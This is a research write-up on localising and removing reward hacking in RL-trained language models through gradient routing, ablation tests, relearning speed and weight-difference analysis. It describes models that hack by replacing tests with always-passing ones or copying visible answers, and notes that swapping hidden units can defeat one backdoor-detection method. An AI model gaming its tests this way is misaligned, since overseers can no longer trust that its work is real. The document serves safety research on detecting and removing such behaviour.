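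Ward and colleagues attribute preemption to a smaller advantage for unflagged hacks once flagged ones are common. To test this, suppose a group of 16 answers contains twelve flagged hacks with a reward of 1.1, three honest answers with 1.0, and one unflagged hack with 1.1. The ordinary GRPO baseline is the mean of all 16 rewards, 1.081, so the unflagged hack exceeds it by only 0.019. GRAFT leaves the flagged hacks out of its baseline, which lowers it to 1.025 and raises the margin to 0.075.

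If the other 15 answers were all honest, the margin would be 0.094. Flagged hacks reduce this margin by about 80% under the ordinary baseline but by only 20% under GRAFT's. The standard deviation still includes the flagged hacks, so dividing by it gives an advantage of 1.9, compared with 3.9 if the other answers were all honest. GRAFT therefore weakens the training signal from each unflagged hack by about half, whereas ordinary GRPO would weaken it by almost 90%.

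Preemption under GRAFT must therefore work mainly by making unflagged hacks rare. If flagged hacks grow from almost nothing to three quarters of all answers and displace everything else in proportion, unflagged hacks become a quarter as common. The average displacement was smaller in the number puzzles, where flagged hacks rose from 2% to at most 38% of answers. By the same calculation, that would reduce unflagged hacks from about 2.8% to 1.8%. The effect may have been greater on puzzles the model could not solve, where an unflagged hack would have earned the largest advantage. If flagged hacks made up 90% of the answers there, unflagged hacks would be about a tenth as common. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why unflagged hacks never became common.

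Preemption also can't explain why the deployed model hacked less than the original, 1.6% against 4.7%. If the always-active weights had only failed to learn about hacking, the rate should have stayed about the same. Anchor updates probably didn't cause the drop, since the rate was even lower without them. The model may have hacked less because it had become better at solving the puzzles, or the always-active weights may have learned to counteract the module.

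Even when preemption succeeds, it protects the model only while the module is there to earn the reward. The deployed model still hacks occasionally, so if developers later train it in the same environment without the module, it will again produce hacks that training can reinforce.

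## How can one check which parameters hold the misbehaviour?

A deployed model that rarely hacks can still contain much of what hacking requires. The simplest way to check is to switch the parts of the network on and off separately.

### Running each part alone

Ward and colleagues froze the pretrained model, so they could run the same network in four versions:

| Version | What its hack rate shows |
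|---|---|
| Neither branch | how often the model hacked before training |
| Both branches | whether training increased hacking |
| Always-active branch only | whether hacking remains after removal |
| Module only | whether the module is enough to cause hacking |

From these comparisons in the number puzzles, they conclude that the hacking was entirely in the module by the end of training. The tests can't quite establish that, because a weaker second copy in the always-active weights might have almost no visible effect.

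Suppose again that a score controls the probability of a hack. It starts at −3.9 and the module adds 8. The always-active weights have either learned nothing about hacking or hold a weak copy that adds 1.

| Test | Hack rate with no copy | Hack rate with a weak copy |
|---|---|---|
| Both branches | 98% | 99% |
| Module only | 98% | 98% |
| Always-active branch only | 2% | 5% |
| Always-active branch only, with a prompt that adds 4 | 52% | 75% |

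Running the module alone can't reveal the copy, because doing so switches off the weights that contain it. In the deployed model, the copy raises the expected number of hacks on 100 prompts from two to about five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A prompt that asks for hacks distinguishes models with the copy from those without it much better, unless the always-active weights have also learned to counteract the module, as they may have in Qwen3-32B.

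A removal test also requires evidence that the combined model had learned the behaviour. The strictest Wikipedia model that Shilov and colleagues trained already performed poorly on biology with its module on, so most of its lack of knowledge on the subject after removal came from the restrictions on training.

Removing a component can also give a misleading picture of the intact network, because other components may partly compensate for the loss, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports for attention layers. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* instead attributes much of this apparent repair to components that already oppose the deleted one in the intact model. If one component raises the output by 5 and another responds by lowering it by 2, deleting the first removes both effects, so the output falls by only 3 even though nothing has compensated for the loss.

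This makes it hard to say how much the module contributed to the combined model. It doesn't affect the comparison between the deployed and pretrained models, which differ only in the always-active branch. If the deployed model hacks more than the pretrained one, training that branch must have caused the increase.

### Testing in other environments

The module and the always-active weights may each have learned something broader than the hacks in the training environment. Ward and colleagues therefore tested the models from the number puzzles on two sets of programming problems that also allowed hacking, one from LeetCode and one from HumanEval, a standard collection of short Python exercises. The last two columns give the share of HumanEval problems solved and the average share of hidden LeetCode tests passed.

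| Model | Hacks, HumanEval | Hacks, LeetCode | Skill, HumanEval | Skill, LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.4% | 11.5% | 60.5% | 28.7% |
| Combined model | 8.7% | 39.6% | 67.0% | 27.2% |
| Deployed model | 1.2% | 9.9% | 68.9% | 31.3% |
| Two branches without routing, one removed | 3.0% | 24.5% | 72.5% | 29.0% |

The last row shows that the test can detect hacking that has stayed in the always-active weights, because without routing the remaining branch still hacked on LeetCode about twice as often as the original model. With routing, the test found no hacking above the original model's rate.

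On HumanEval, the combined model mostly replaced the tests with ones that always pass, as it had in the puzzles. On LeetCode, it mostly copied the visible answers. Transfer varied greatly between the eight training runs, with standard deviations of 7.7 percentage points on HumanEval and 15.1 on LeetCode.

Hacking carried over to only one of the five further prompt formats, in which the model could see the LeetCode tests but not edit them. In that format, the combined model hacked in 40.6% of cases, compared with 12.3% for the original model. One can learn almost nothing about which parameters hold the hacking from a removal test in the other four formats, because the module didn't cause any hacking there, and a copy of the behaviour in the always-active weights could also have caused none.

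### How quickly does the behaviour come back?

Some weights contribute nothing to a behaviour but would learn it quickly. In the earlier example with two weights per component, the always-active component contributes a × b. If b is zero, it contributes nothing, whether a is 0.1 or 1. But once training resumes, b grows ten times faster if a is 1, and a × b initially grows a hundred times faster. Retraining the deployed model would distinguish these two cases, while removing the component would not.

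Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied this idea to unlearning, which tries to delete knowledge from a finished model. They retrained models on some of the deleted facts and tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first set. This recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, so most of the information must still have been in the weights. Their results also suggest that an unlearning method can look more thorough when it is tested on knowledge added in a separate fine-tuning stage than on knowledge from pretraining. Testing removal on a hack that the model learned late in training might therefore overestimate how well it would work on a hack the model could already produce.

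Shilov and colleagues retrained all the weights of their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models on an equal mixture of biology and other articles. They counted the steps until each model predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model that had been trained on all the articles from the start. Each step contained about 260,000 biology tokens.

| How the researchers had removed biology | Steps to regain it |
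|---|---|
| Gradient routing | 350 |
| Strict filter (no biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science articles) | 350 |
| Weak filter (no biology articles) | 325 |
| RMU, a standard unlearning method | 50 |

The routed model took as long to learn the biology as one that had never seen the biology articles or those on related subjects. This is good evidence that its always-active weights did not hold most of the biology in an easily recoverable form, whereas the model treated with RMU apparently did.

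A model can also relearn slowly because it is worse at everything. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), some versions of Llama-3.1-8B recovered little of the deleted knowledge because unlearning had ruined their general behaviour. The routed Wikipedia model was slightly weaker than the filtered ones on general subjects, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with earlier versions of the filtered models that matched the routed model's general knowledge. The routed model still took about as many steps to relearn as the one with the weak filter.

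However, its biology loss fell faster than the weak-filter model's at first. Shilov and colleagues suggest that routing removed some of the knowledge only superficially. The total number of steps doesn't show this, so the early part of the curve is probably more useful for detecting a weak remaining copy.

An unlearned model should be compared with one that never learned the material, though even then the result can depend on the data. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators that had unlearned one category with generators retrained without it. After brief retraining, every unlearned model produced fewer images of the forgotten category than the comparison model when the data were handwritten digits, but more when they were celebrity faces. Each result came from a single run. Slower relearning than the comparison model's does not necessarily mean more thorough removal, because the unlearned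 model may be damaged or may actively suppress the category.

A similar test for reward hacking could use a fixed set of hacks to train both the deployed model and an equally skilled model that had learned the task without hacking. Reinforcement learning would be less suitable because a model that hacks more often at the start would also generate more hacks to learn from. Its retraining speed would then partly duplicate the information from its initial hack rate.

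### When useful skill goes with the module

The opposite error is storing too much in the module. Honest answers also update both branches, so the module can learn part of the intended task, although anchor updates help limit the loss.

Comparing honest performance before and after removal may not reveal the loss. Suppose the combined model hacks on 30% of problems and solves 40% of the rest, which is 28% of the total. The deployed model never hacks and solves 32%. The success rate per honest attempt has fallen from 40% to 32%, even though the share of all problems solved honestly has risen by 4 percentage points. Even this comparison assumes that the problems the combined model hacked were no harder than the others. The LeetCode results in the table above have the same ambiguity, because the deployed model did better than the combined one while hacking much less.

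A better test uses prompts on which the model can't hack or doesn't tend to. The four formats to which hacking didn't transfer nearly meet this condition. In those formats, removing the module lowered task performance by 3 to 7 percentage points, which suggests that the module held some useful programming skill.

For knowledge, Shilov and colleagues express the loss as wasted computing power. A raw difference in loss is hard to interpret, because reducing it from 10 to 9 takes far less training than reducing it from 3 to 2. They trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted the curve

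loss = α × C^(−β)

where C is the computing power used in training and α and β are fitted constants. For any other model, the curve then gives the computing power an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss.

By this measure, routing lost 38% on medicine, chemistry and earth science, much more than on general subjects. The weak filter lost 7% on those neighbouring subjects and the strict filter 67%. Biology articles also contain some medicine and chemistry, so even the weak filter caused a loss, and not all of the 38% is due to routing. The always-active weights may also never have learned some of this knowledge, in which case removing the module did not cause the whole loss. Isolating the effect of removal would require measuring the combined model on the same scale.

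### Where does the behaviour go if there is no module?

Most reinforcement learning has no module designated to learn the misbehaviour, but researchers can still compare a model's weights before and after training to try to find where it learned to hack.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that training changed only 5% to 30% of the parameters across ten models and seven training algorithms. In two cases, they repeated the training with all the other parameters frozen and got almost the same model, with 94% and 90.5% of the weights matching the first result.

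The changes to this small set of parameters were spread over every layer and nearly every matrix, so developers could not remove them as a compact region. The models had also learned useful behaviour through these changes, so deleting them would undo that too.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute part of this sparsity to rounding in the stored weights. In the common bfloat16 format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

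Zhu and colleagues also compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that both had changed by the number that at least one had changed. In one middle layer, this overlap was 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. They conclude that where the weights change depends mainly on the pretrained model. So a hack and an honest skill could change many of the same weights, and in that case a map of those weights would not distinguish them.

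The direction of the changes might be more specific. The change in a weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple components,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component detects one pattern v in the layer's input and pushes the layer's output in one direction u, with strength σ. The component with the largest σ gives the main direction of change.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems with a loophole. They measured how similar the main direction after 20 steps was to the main direction after 80, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The similarity averaged about 0.8 in a run without hacking and was roughly 0.2 lower in a run with hacking. In the hacking run's least similar layers, it sometimes fell below 0.1.

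The drop occurred in nearly all types of weight matrix, so it does not show which parameters hold the misbehaviour. It may not be specific to hacking either. The hacking run reached a high reward within about 50 steps, between the two measurements, and a model that switched between harmless strategies might show the same drop.

An intervention gives somewhat stronger evidence. Deng and colleagues first trained a model briefly on clean examples, then restricted reinforcement learning to the main output directions from that training. With ordinary training, the model began to exploit the loophole within about 50 steps, but with only five or ten allowed directions it did not do so for about 200 steps. After two passes through the data, the restricted model scored 0.51 to 0.53 without the loophole, compared with zero after ordinary training. Learning to exploit the loophole quickly thus seems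 to require changes outside the clean directions, at least in this one small model. The researchers describe the study as preliminary.

Research on backdoors shows why it matters to compare the weight changes with those from harmless fine-tuning. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found that harmless and backdoored fine-tuning changed the weights by similar amounts and mostly in the same directions, with the backdoor redirecting only a few. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tries to identify backdoors by translating the output directions of the largest components into words. The method covers only matrices that write a layer's output, so it misses a backdoor learned entirely in the matrices that read the input. Swapping hidden units can also defeat it, because this changes the weights greatly without changing what the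 network computes.

One can test directly how weights affect behaviour by exchanging them between two trained models. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems, one with a loose reward and one with a strict reward. The loose reward checked only small inputs, so programs could earn it even if they were far too slow for large ones, while the strict reward checked every test. The weight difference between the two versions was spread almost evenly over the 64 layers, and the ten largest components of each matrix accounted for only 10% to 19% of it.

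The effect on behaviour was much more concentrated. Exchanging the first or last 16 layers hardly changed how often the programs were too slow. Exchanging the middle 32 reproduced the whole difference between the models, and eight of those layers accounted for about half of it. The size of a weight change was therefore a poor guide to its importance for this behaviour.

This is the most direct evidence that a misbehaviour can be located in a network without a designated module, though the misbehaviour here, writing slow programs, is a mild form of reward hacking. Zheng and colleagues needed a second model, trained with a better reward, to locate it. A developer could replace the middle layers with those from the second model but could not simply delete them, because they also handle much of the model's ordinary processing.
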